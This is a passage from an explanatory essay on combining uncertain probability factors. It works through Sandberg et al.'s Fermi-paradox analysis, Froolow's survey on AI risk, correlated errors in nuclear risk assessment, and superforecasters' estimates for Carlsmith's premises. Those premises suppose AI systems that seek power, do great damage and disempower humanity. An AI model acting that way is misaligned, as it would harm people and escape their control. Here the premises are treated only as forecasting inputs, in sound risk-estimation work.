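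A simulation with independent factors therefore can't change an estimate that the assessor made by multiplying means, but it will change one she made by multiplying medians. The cut-off lognormal from the discussion of shapes had a median of 8.7% and a mean of 13%. Three such factors give 0.07% if she multiplies the medians and 0.22% if she multiplies the means. The simulated mean would be about 0.22%, so an estimate made from medians would triple because means had replaced them.

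The two averages can be far apart even with only two factors. Suppose each factor is either 10% or 90%, with equal chances, and the two are independent. There are four equally likely products:

| | Second factor is 10% | Second factor is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| First factor is 10% | 1% | 9% |
| First factor is 90% | 9% | 81% |

The mean is 25%, which is 50% × 50%, as the proof requires. The median and the geometric mean (the fourth root of the four products multiplied together) are both 9%.

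### Why the mean is the number to bet on

If the assessor has to give one probability for the event, it should be the mean, 25%, just as 50% was the right probability for the gambler's coin. The simulation can show why if, after drawing the two factors, the computer tosses a weighted coin for each, so that the disaster either happens in that run or doesn't. In 400 typical runs, each combination of factors will come up about 100 times, and the disaster will happen in about 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of the 400.

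An assessor who used the median would accept $9 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and would lose an average of $16 per ticket. Her expected Brier score would also be worse, at 0.213 against 0.188 for someone who says 25%. This holds even if the event can happen only once, because she doesn't know which of the four cases she is in.

The median and the spread matter if she can learn more before deciding. In three of the four cases the risk is 9% or less, so finding out which case she is in would probably bring good news. Suppose the disaster would cost her $100 and complete protection costs $20. If she has to decide now, she should buy it, since her expected loss without it is $25. If she can learn the factors first, she will buy protection only in the 81% case. Her average cost is then $9.75, made up of $5 for protection and $4.75 for losses in the other cases, so learning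 the factors first is worth up to $10.25 to her. If she already knew that both factors were exactly 50%, the risk would still be 25%, but she would have nothing more to learn about them.

### Counting civilisations

The spread also matters when the question is whether a count is zero. In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. Our galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that this puzzle comes largely from multiplying single best guesses.

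Sandberg and colleagues start with an invented example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew the factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

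The mean number of civilisations is still 100 in the simulation, because the factors are independent. The median is only about 9, but a minority of runs with thousands of civilisations raises the mean. If the factors in a run imply an expected number N, the chance of an empty galaxy is approximately e⁻ᴺ, which is negligible when N is 100, 37% when N is 1 and 90% when N is 0.1. The correct probability is the average of these chances over all runs, and almost all of it comes from runs with low N. Using the mean N of 100 in the formula instead gives an answer that is too small by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

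For a more realistic estimate, Sandberg and colleagues used the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors: the yearly rate of star formation, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the shares of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Published estimates of the number of civilisations range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

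They simulated this equation in two ways. First they collected the values earlier writers had published for each factor. They then picked one value at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. One run might combine an optimist's view of how often life begins with a pessimist's view of how long civilisations last. For the second simulation, they used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty about each factor.

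| | Redrawing published values | Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of civilisations | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median number | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

We can calculate the mean in the last column without simulation by multiplying the means of the seven distributions. This gives about 28 million civilisations, close to the simulated 27 million. The same distributions also give a 52% chance that we have no neighbours, and only that figure bears on whether the silence should surprise us.

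The result in that column depends heavily on one factor, the share of habitable planets that develop life. Sandberg and colleagues gave the underlying rate a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, since nobody knows how life begins. Even when they set the other six factors to the most optimistic published values, they got a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Raising the median rate ten-billion-fold changed little, because the distribution extends so far below the median. A biologist with good evidence that life begins easily would reject such a wide distribution and therefore most of the result.

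The simulation can also use an observation about the product to update the factors. Seeing no aliens lowers the probability of every combination of factors that predicts many aliens, and it changes the estimate of the most uncertain factor most. The median estimate of the share of planets that develop life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the observation used, while the median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime fell by a factor of about two at most. Seeing no aliens is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare, and only weak evidence that civilisations tend to destroy themselves.

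### Froolow's survey on AI risk

In 2022 Froolow, the health-economics modeller who turned Carlsmith's chain into a race, applied the Fermi paper's method to AI risk in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He posts under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, and he entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is built.

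Froolow surveyed readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk. He got 42 responses, 14 of them from people who described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey used a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed someone builds AGI, set no deadline, and added a factor to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe. Respondents estimated each factor given the earlier ones, and also estimated the whole risk directly.

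| Factor | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
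| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Direct estimate** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Froolow attributes almost all of the gap between the experts and the full group to the fifth factor, whether anyone could contain a dangerous AI. That factor contributes the most, but on a logarithmic scale it accounts for only about 60% of the gap between the two groups' products. The third factor accounts for roughly another 20%.

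Froolow then sampled from the answers, as Sandberg and colleagues had done with published values. For each factor, he drew one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the draws, so a single product could combine the opinions of six people. He repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. He averaged them using the geometric mean of odds and got 1.6%. He concluded that the risk was almost ten times lower than most experts thought, and that we probably live in a world where it is below 3%.

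He explains the drop by pointing out that high draws can't compensate for low ones. Four factors of 60% followed by one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth factor of 100% can't raise the product. This explains why most of the products are small, but it can't explain a fall in the mean, because the proof above applies to these draws too. The products with no low draws are large enough to keep the mean equal to the product of the factor means.

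### How one survey gave such different averages

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from Froolow's use of the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 99% is odds of 99. Froolow converted the probabilities to odds, took their geometric mean and converted the result back to a probability. He preferred this method because in an ordinary (arithmetic) mean, 99% and 99.99% count as practically the same opinion, although someone who answers 99.99% is claiming to be far more certain. The method can't handle answers of 0% or 100%, so he changed those to 1% and 99%.

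This average is closer than the ordinary mean to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. For answers of 50% and 99% it gives 91% rather than 74.5%, and for answers of 1% and 50% it gives 9% rather than 25.5%. The method therefore raised the averages for individual factors, where most answers were well above 50%, and lowered the average of the products, most of which were close to zero.

Froolow used the geometric mean of odds at different points in the two calculations. For the 18.7%, he averaged the answers to each question and then multiplied the six averages. For the 1.6%, he multiplied first and then averaged. The order matters for this mean, though not for ordinary means of independent factors. In the example with factors of 10% or 90%, the geometric mean of odds is 50% for each factor, so averaging first gives 25%, while averaging the four products gives 12.5% from the same beliefs.

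When a reader asked about the discrepancy, Froolow acknowledged changing methods partway through. He said that people implicitly averaged each factor and then multiplied when they used a chain like Carlsmith's, and that he wanted to show how different the result could be.

Readers' questions produced several more figures from the same answers:

| Calculation | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
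|---|---|---|
| Average each factor, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Redraw answers from different people, multiply, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

One reader had predicted that the first two figures in the "ordinary mean" column would agree, but they differ by 0.09 percentage points. Froolow thought missing survey answers caused the difference, though chance alone would be enough to explain it. If the products have a standard deviation of about 15 points, the mean of 5,000 of them has a random error of about 0.2 points.

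The estimate therefore falls from 18.7% to 1.6% in three steps. Switching to ordinary means for the factors lowers it to 9.74%. Simulating barely changes it, to 9.65%. Switching back to the geometric mean of odds for the products lowers it to 1.6%.

### The dispute over 1.6%

Several readers objected that if the 5,000 products describe worlds we might live in, the overall probability has to be their ordinary mean, 9.65%. One of them showed that 1.6% contradicts Froolow's own distribution. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulations, and those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

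Others defended the geometric mean of odds as a way of pooling forecasts, and said it had done well in two large comparisons. That is a reasonable argument for using it on 42 people's answers to the same question, but the 5,000 products aren't anyone's forecasts. Froolow himself treats them as possible worlds when he says we probably live in a low-risk one. If he had pooled the forecasts for each factor and then multiplied the results, he would have got 18.7% again.

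Almost every respondent had put the overall risk above 1.6%. Froolow replied that nearly everyone who used the Drake equation had also expected many civilisations, until Sandberg and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty. The comparison fails because a mean number of civilisations isn't the probability of an empty galaxy, so Sandberg and colleagues had to calculate that probability separately. Froolow's respondents had estimated the probability of catastrophe itself, and the product in each run already was that probability. In both cases, the correct method is to calculate the chance of the event in each run and take the ordinary mean.

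Froolow said he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, which gave the 1.6%, and no principled reason for choosing it over the ordinary mean in this case. His main point was that any single average hides the distribution. He compared it to buying a house in a neighbourhood where the average risk of an electrical fire is 10% a year. If some houses have a 50% risk because a careless electrician wired them, and the others have a 1% risk, then no house has a 10% risk, and the owner should find out who wired hers before deciding what to do.

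He used the simulation to look for the equivalent question about AI. He separated the runs with a risk below 3% from those above 35%, and compared the answers drawn in each group. Some factors, including the incentives to build AGI, hardly differed between the groups. The third and fifth factors differed most, and he suggested that funders study whether people could contain a dangerous AI. Any assessor can sort her simulated products this way to find which factors would change her estimate most if she knew more about them.

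The house analogy holds only if the spread reflects facts someone could discover, and a survey doesn't establish that. A reader described two people who both put the chance of survival at 50%. One thinks it depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The other thinks making AI safe is either easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance, and doesn't know which. The survey records the same answer for both, although only the second person thinks we could be in either a high-risk or a low-risk world. If all 42 respondents had been like the first, Froolow's simulation would have produced the same distribution, because it measures only how much people disagree.

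For the same reason, a large share of low-risk results doesn't show that reducing the risk is a poor use of money. Suppose two analysts agree that a dangerous outcome has a 10% chance. One splits this into equal chances of a 1% and a 19% risk. The other splits it into a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk. If the two cases in the second distribution differ because of a policy that people can still influence, there is plenty of useful work to do, even though the outcome may look already settled.

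The 1.6% also depended on a few very low answers. When a reader asked about removing the most extreme tenth of answers to each question, Froolow found that the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. It isn't clear from his reply whether he removed the highest answers as well as the lowest. One careless or extreme respondent can move a geometric mean a long way. If 42 people all give 60% for a factor and one of them then changes her answer to 0.01%, the ordinary mean falls to 58.6%, but the geometric mean falls to 49%, and it would fall further if her answer were even lower. (For numbers as small as most of the products, a geometric mean of odds behaves almost identically.) Froolow called this sensitivity an important limitation that he had overlooked, and said he didn't know enough about AI to judge whether the lowest answers should be removed.

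The last objection is that redrawing separates answers that belong together, and changing the average does not fix this. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for all six factors and another gives 99% for all six. Their own products are one in a million and 94%, with an ordinary mean of 47%. If a computer draws each factor from either person at random, the mean product falls to 2.6%, because nearly every run mixes the pessimist's high numbers with the optimist's low ones. But someone who thinks one of the two is right, and doesn't know which, should say 47%. Redrawing treats their disagreements about the six factors as unrelated, when they probably have a common cause.

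Froolow agreed that this was the most serious weakness. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* describes the method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if people build AGI by copying human brains, it might be easier both to invent and to make safe, so the simulation shouldn't draw those two factors independently. He thought a better statistician could solve the problem. He also found more correlation among the survey answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the question of how hard safe systems are to build. He considered this too little to change his conclusion that low-risk results are the most common.

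When Froolow kept each person's six answers together, the ordinary mean was 17.3% (bottom row of the table of averages), compared with 9.65% when the computer mixed them. This suggests that mixing the answers lowered the estimated risk by nearly half, although the comparison is inexact because some people skipped questions. Froolow considered an error of that size tolerable in an estimate that was uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

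## Finding errors that the factors share

Froolow's simulation nearly halved the estimated risk by mixing different people's answers, as if a person's judgement of one factor were unconnected to their judgement of the next. People use "correlation" both for this kind of connection between judgements and for connections between the events themselves. An assessor can handle connected events by asking the right questions, but errors can remain connected however carefully she asks.

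### Three problems called correlation

Events in a chain often depend on each other, as when the storm that cuts a hospital's mains supply also floods its generator. Experts account for this dependence when they estimate each factor as though the earlier events had happened.

One assessor's errors can also depend on each other. Suppose the hospital's engineer correctly asks how often a storm cuts the mains, then how often the generator fails in such a storm. She answers 10% and 20%, which gives a 2% chance of a blackout each year. But she took both answers from the same out-of-date flood map, so both are half what they should be. The correct figures are 20% and 40%, which give a risk of 8%.

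Several experts can share an error too. If the hospital consults nine more engineers who use the same map, their answers will agree with hers, and averaging all ten won't remove the mistake.

Careful conditioning helps forecasters ask the right question about each factor, but it doesn't prevent these errors in their answers. An engineer who distrusted the map could do better by reasoning that if a storm has cut the mains, the map has probably understated the danger, and then raising her probability that the generator fails. If she adjusted perfectly, her estimate would be the right average over the cases where the map is good and where it is bad, but this method doesn't help with a belief that nobody has thought to doubt.

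A table of factors doesn't show whether the factors share an error. Two assessors could each publish six factors of 10%, all with 90% ranges from 4.4% to 23%. One might have used six unrelated bodies of evidence, while the other derived all six factors from a single assumption about how fast a technology will improve. Their tables would be identical, and both products would be one in a million, but the second assessor's product could easily be off by a much larger multiple.

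### How shared error widens the range

We can calculate how much larger by measuring each factor's error as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the stated value to the correct one. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, so the log error of the product is the sum of the factors' log errors. We assume that each of the n errors has a standard deviation of σ and that each pair has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means the two errors are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same.

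The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of ρσ², so

variance of the log product = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of factors if the errors are unrelated, and in proportion to the number of factors if they are identical.

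In the example of the two assessors, n is 6 and σ is 0.5, so each factor's range extends about 2.3-fold (e^(1.645 × 0.5)) in either direction. The table shows the effect on the product.

| Correlation between errors | Range extends, either way | 90% range, per million | Mean, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 times | 0.13 to 7.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 17 times | 0.06 to 17 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 43 times | 0.02 to 43 | 14 |
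| 1 | 139 times | 0.007 to 139 | about 90 |

The errors in any two factors have a correlation of 0.5 if half the variance of each error comes from one belief that affects all the factors and the rest is specific to each factor. The correlation may well be higher for the assessor who derived every estimate from one assumption.

The last column gives the mean, which is the single probability to bet on. If the factors are independent, the simulated mean equals the product of the factors' means. Shared error can raise it, because runs in which every factor is high become more common, and those runs have very large products. Here a correlation of 0.5 makes the mean more than six times as high.

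These figures assume small factors. A factor of 65% can't be 2.3 times too low, because a probability can't exceed 100%. For the same reason, Carlsmith's 5% can be at most 20 times too low, even if its factors share an error, but there is no such limit on how much too high it could be.

The formula also gives the condition under which a product beats a direct estimate. Let τ be the standard deviation of the direct estimate's log error. If neither method is biased on average, the product has the smaller typical error when

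nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] < τ²

For a six-factor decomposition to be more accurate than a direct estimate, each factor's error must be below 41% of the direct estimate's error if the factors' errors are independent. The limit falls to 22% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 17% if they have a correlation of 1.

An assessor who is wrong about how fast a technology improves will probably misjudge the overall risk even if she estimates it directly. Splitting the question makes her estimate worse only if the mistaken belief distorts the combined factors more than it would have distorted the direct estimate.

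If m experts' estimates each have variance σ² and their errors have pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m, which contains the same bracketed term. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two. This is why Fortuna and Bertalanič gained so little from averaging 30 answers by the same language model.

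### Two valves with one failure rate

Nuclear engineers face a simple version of shared error. Reactors often have two identical valves so that one can do the job if the other fails. Analysts may be unsure how often this type of valve fails, and they use the same data for both, so an error in that data affects both estimates. Apostolakis and Kaplan described this effect in 1981, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it the state-of-knowledge correlation in its guidance.

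Suppose the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The mean is 5%, and squaring it gives a 0.25% chance that both valves fail. But the two valves have the same rate. The chance that both fail is 0.01% if the rate is low and 0.81% if it is high, which averages 0.41%. In general, for an uncertain rate X,

mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

so squaring the mean gives too low an answer unless the analyst knows the rate exactly.

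The two failures would be independent for someone who knew the rate, so they are linked for the analyst only because she doesn't know it. If one valve fails, she should suspect that the rate is 9% and raise the other valve's chance of failing from 5% to 8.2%. She would get the right mean if she conditioned perfectly, but not if she looked up 5% in a table for each valve.

The gap grows quickly with uncertainty. Suppose the failure rate has a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times its median. Then σ is ln 10 ÷ 1.645, or 1.40. For a lognormal, the mean of X² is e^(σ²) times the square of the mean, and here that factor is about 7. If the median rate is one in 1,000, the mean is 2.7 in 1,000. Squaring the mean gives 7 in a million, but the chance that both valves fail is about 50 in a million. For three identical valves with very small failure rates, cubing the mean gives an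 answer about 360 times too low.

In an NRC example that uses data from Apostolakis and Kaplan, each of two motor-operated valves has a mean failure probability of 0.15%. Treating the valves as independent understates the mean probability of losing both by a factor of 2.7. It also understates the variance by a factor of about 50, and so the standard deviation by a factor of about seven.

In a simulation, analysts can fix this by drawing the failure rate once per run and using it for both valves. They should do this before simplifying the model, because they usually simplify by discarding combinations of failures that look rarer than some cut-off, such as one in a billion per year. They may discard an important combination if they have treated its failures as independent.

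The effect on a whole reactor study is usually modest. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance from the American electricity industry's research institute, reports that it raises the frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several models. A reactor's total risk is a sum over many accident sequences, and the effect is small if most of the important ones don't involve two parts with the same uncertain rate.

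It can be large for particular accidents, such as EPRI's example of several valves rupturing together. In *Probabilistic Analysis of the Interfacing System Loss-of-Coolant Accident* (1978), Leverenz, Garcia and Kelly studied this type of accident, a failure of the barriers between a reactor's high-pressure cooling system and the low-pressure system that injects emergency water.

EPRI also calculated how much of the total risk can come from pairs of parts with a shared rate before the mean is off by 10%. The limit is about 18% of the total if the rate's 95th percentile is three times its median, and about 2% if it is ten times the median. An estimate like Carlsmith's comes entirely from one chain of factors. If those factors depend on the same uncertain input, the resulting error can affect the whole estimate, so the reassuring results from reactor studies don't apply.

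The NRC notes that the correlation weakens as plants collect separate data for different uses of a component. An assessor of catastrophic risk can similarly seek different evidence for each factor, or assign the factors to people who rely on different sources.

### When one cause disables every safeguard

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several parts at once, such as a flood or a technician making the same mistake when setting two valves. It would be a problem even if the analyst knew every failure rate exactly.

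Suppose a plant has two pumps, and each fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the plant loses both pumps 0.01% of the time. Now suppose one in ten of each pump's failures comes from a cause that stops both. The chance of losing both is then 0.1% from the shared cause plus 0.9% × 0.9% from separate failures, or about 0.108%. That is about eleven times the chance with independent failures, and the shared cause accounts for over 90% of it. A third pump of the same type would hardly help if the shared cause stopped that one too.

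This kind of failure threatened the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio on 9 June 1985. The plant was running at 90% power when it lost part of the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down, and then all the feedwater stopped, including the backup supply. According to the NRC's *Issue 125*, both steam generators boiled dry and could no longer remove heat from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened three times. The third time, it stuck open for a while, which made recovery harder.

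The backup system had more than one pump so that a single failure would not stop the water. But each pump's water had to pass through an isolation valve, and NRC's *Issue 122*, written after the event, lists a common-mode failure of these valves in the closed position as a way to lose the entire backup supply. Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities would miss that route. NRC's *Issue 123* records a wider concern that licensing requirements didn't adequately address common-cause failures, even highly probable ones. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often such failures happen, but it shows that duplicate equipment doesn't guarantee independent protection.

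The NRC wants analysts to model common causes and shared failure rates separately, because accounting for one does not account for the other. The two can also affect different groups of parts. A common cause might stop all the pumps in one cooling system, while the same uncertain failure rate applies to every pump of that type in the plant. EPRI notes that the two often affect the same parts, and that the common cause usually adds more to the mean.

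Earthquakes are harder to model because they shake every part at once but may break only some. Analysts have usually assumed that parts fail either independently or all together, although the truth is somewhere in between. A report for the NRC recommends a more refined method, supported by records of equipment tests and real earthquakes. No comparable records exist for the steps towards an unprecedented catastrophe.

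Reactor analysts sometimes use a cruder safeguard for human error, a minimum combined probability. If five operator mistakes each have a 1% chance, multiplying gives one in ten billion, but fatigue or bad training could easily cause all five. American guidance suggests that the combined probability of all the operator errors in one accident sequence shouldn't go below about one in 100,000 without a specific justification. The minimum is a matter of judgement, but it stops an analyst from reaching a tiny probability just by listing more mistakes.

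### Limits when nobody knows the dependence

An assessor may have a probability for each of several events but no idea how they depend on each other. She can still set limits on the chance that all of them happen, known as the Fréchet bounds:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all n events) ≤ the smallest of the p's

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

The upper limit holds because a combination of events can't be more probable than any one of them. The lower limit comes from adding the chances that each event doesn't happen. If six events each have a 95% chance of happening, each has a 5% chance of not happening. The chance that at least one doesn't happen is then at most 6 × 5%, or 30%, so the chance that all six happen is at least 70%. The probability of all six can therefore be anywhere from 70% to 95%, compared with 74% if the events are independent.

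Those limits are tight enough to be useful, but moderate probabilities give much wider ones. If six events each have a 60% probability, the probability that all six happen can be anywhere from 0 to 60%. That range includes the correct total of 26.6% from the example of the hard and easy worlds, where each step also had a 60% chance taken alone.

An assessor can raise the lower limit if she is confident that no event makes the next one less likely. The joint probability is then lowest when the events are independent, so the range for six events at 95% each shrinks to between 74% and 95%. This assumption isn't always safe, as the example of governments shutting down dangerous AI systems showed.

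The upper limit is often the useful one for safeguards. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, they fail together at most 1% of the time. Someone who can tolerate a 1% risk therefore doesn't need to argue about dependence, but someone who needs the risk to be one in 10,000 has to show that the safeguards are close to independent.

The bounds use each event's unconditional probability. Carlsmith doesn't need them because his later credences are conditional on his earlier premises, so multiplying his credences gives a single probability. The bounds also don't allow for errors in the probabilities. If each of the six could be anywhere from 90% to 98%, the bounds widen to 40% and 98%.

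### Averaging experts before or after multiplying

When a panel of experts estimates the same factors, multiplying each expert's estimates together before averaging across the panel preserves the links between that expert's answers, while averaging each factor first discards them.

| | First factor | Second factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Pessimist | 80% | 80% | 64% |
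| Average | 50% | 50% | 34% |

Averaging the two experts' products gives 34%. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives 25%.

The difference is the covariance between their answers. Write each expert's answers as x̄ + u and ȳ + v, where x̄ and ȳ are the panel's averages and u and v are her departures from them. Her product is x̄ȳ + x̄v + ȳu + uv. The departures average zero across the panel, so the two middle terms disappear and

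average of the products = x̄ȳ + average of uv

The last term is the covariance. In the table it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percentage points, for both experts. Averaging each factor first leaves only x̄ȳ. In the earlier example of two experts with opposite views, the covariance was negative, so averaging each factor first gave the higher answer.

A geometric mean gives 16% whether pooling the experts' answers comes before or after multiplying the factors, but it ignores the covariance between the factors. It depends only on the values given for each factor, so it would still be 16% if the experts swapped their answers to the second question and each expert's answers no longer agreed with each other.

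Whether to average or multiply first depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them is right about the technology and an outsider can't tell which, the outsider should average their products, which gives 34%. But if both factors are really 50%, and the experts disagree because one habitually gives low numbers and the other high ones, averaging each factor first cancels these habits and gives the correct 25%. Averaging the products would overstate the risk.

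Real panels probably contain both. An analyst can calculate the result in both orders and, if the two results differ much, ask the experts why their answers were high or low. Froolow's survey answers alone can't show how much of the drop from mixing them came from differing views of AI and how much from habit.

Some studies give each factor to a different specialist. This can reduce shared error, because one person's mistaken belief no longer affects every factor. But each specialist answers only one question, so the analyst can't calculate a covariance. The analyst must also make sure that a specialist on the fifth factor knows the exact assumptions behind the first four.

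### What each remedy asks of experts

To find shared error so that she can correct for it, an assessor can list under each factor the main source she used and the discovery that would most change her number. A source or discovery that appears under several factors is a likely cause of shared error, and she can then make it an explicit part of the model.

The simplest way is to split it into cases, as with the hard and easy worlds. For example, Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth credences (40%, 65% and 40%) all plausibly depend on how well people can detect and correct AI systems that misbehave. The figures below are invented, and the two cases are equally likely.

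| Factor | Correction works well | Correction works badly | Plain average | Correct conditional value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 45% | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 20% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| **Product of the three** | **1.8%** | **30.6%** | **10.4%** | **16.2%** |

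With Carlsmith's other credences unchanged, the total would be 8.0% instead of 5.1%. His 5.1% is still the right product if his 65% and 40% already allowed for what the earlier premises imply about correction. Readers can't tell from the published credences whether they fully did.

With six factors, splitting into two cases requires 13 numbers: six for each case and one for how likely the first case is. All are ordinary probabilities, and Kleinmuntz and colleagues' experiments give some reason to think people do better when they judge by cases. In a simulation, the computer draws a case first and then uses that case's probabilities for all six factors. The work grows quickly with more causes, since two causes with two cases each make four combinations, which require 27 numbers.

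A Bayesian network extends this idea. It is a diagram with an arrow to each event from whatever directly affects it, and a table giving each event's probability for every combination of those influences. It can include several common causes and routes that skip a step, and a computer can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. However, it can require many judgements. If each of six yes-or-no events can depend on all the earlier ones, the network needs 63 probabilities. Analysts reduce this number by leaving out arrows, but each missing arrow means assuming that one thing doesn't directly affect another, and experts have to check those assumptions too.

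Experts can also estimate the correlations between the errors directly. With six factors, they have to estimate 15 correlations, which must be consistent with each other. For example, if the errors in factors A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and the errors in B and C do too, the correlation between the errors in A and C must be at least 0.62. An expert who estimates one pair at a time can easily give a set of correlations that is impossible.

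A more concrete question may help. Suppose an expert's best guess for each of two factors is 10%, with a range extending by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analyst asks what she would say about the second factor if she learned that the first was really 23%, the top of its range. If she would raise the second to 15%, the implied correlation is ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2.3, or about 0.5. (This assumes that her uncertainty is lognormal.)

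| Remedy | Numbers needed for six factors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two cases of one common cause | 13 probabilities | Misses causes that nobody named |
| Complete Bayesian network | 63 probabilities | Too many judgements, or untested missing arrows |
| Correlations | 15, as well as the six ranges | Unfamiliar, and easily inconsistent |
| Fréchet bounds | 6 probabilities | Often too wide, and ignore errors in the probabilities |

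There is little evidence about how well experts judge dependence, and it isn't encouraging. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, refer to a couple of studies that compared experts' performance on single quantities with their performance on the dependence between those quantities. Experts who did well on one task tended to do badly on the other. Two studies can't establish a general rule, but they count against assuming that an expert who gives good ranges will also give good correlations.

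Hanea and Nane recommend asking test questions in exactly the same format as the real ones. An analyst who wants experts to estimate correlations should therefore test them on correlations she can check against data, such as the one between countries' incomes and life expectancies.

Given this evidence, splitting into cases is the better choice when the assessor can name the main shared cause, because experts are more used to making the judgements it requires. To test the effect of any remaining shared error, she can run the simulation with several correlations, such as 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and see whether the decision changes. The calculation takes minutes and requires no new judgement from the experts. If the decision would be different at 0.5, she needs better evidence that the factors' errors are independent before she relies on the narrower range.

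## Checking an estimate that cannot be scored

Varying the assumed correlation between factors shows an assessor how much her estimate depends on that assumption, but the estimate could be badly wrong at every correlation she tries. Although nobody can score the estimate itself, a reviewer can compare it with other estimates of the same risk, score individual factors as their deadlines pass, and test the same experts on questions that can be scored. These checks can uncover mistakes, but passing all of them wouldn't show that the estimate is calibrated.

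### Other estimates of the same risk

The easiest check is to ask the assessor for a direct estimate of the same event that her chain of factors describes. If it differs from the product of her factors, her beliefs are incoherent, but either method can go wrong, so the difference doesn't show which number to change.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises and of all six being true. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters' figures are medians from May 2023, and neither column is a guide to the risk today.

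| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
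| **Product of the six** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall probability given** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters' overall figure is about five times the product of their median estimates for the factors. A gap this large can arise even if every forecaster's estimates are coherent. Suppose one forecaster puts two factors at 10% and 50%, another puts them at 50% and 10%, and a third puts both at 10%. Their products are 5%, 5% and 1%, with a median of 5%. The median for each factor is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%.

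A reviewer therefore has to compare each forecaster's product with her direct estimate. For this purpose, Good Judgment asked each forecaster in its survey whether her product differed significantly from her direct estimate for worlds where all six premises are true, and in which direction.

The direct estimate also has to be a separate judgement. Nine earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave numbers for all six premises and an overall figure. For eight of them, the overall figure is close to the product, so they had probably calculated it, and the agreement is no check on the estimate. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. His six numbers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Some of that gap may come from routes to catastrophe that violate a premise, which the overall figure could include.

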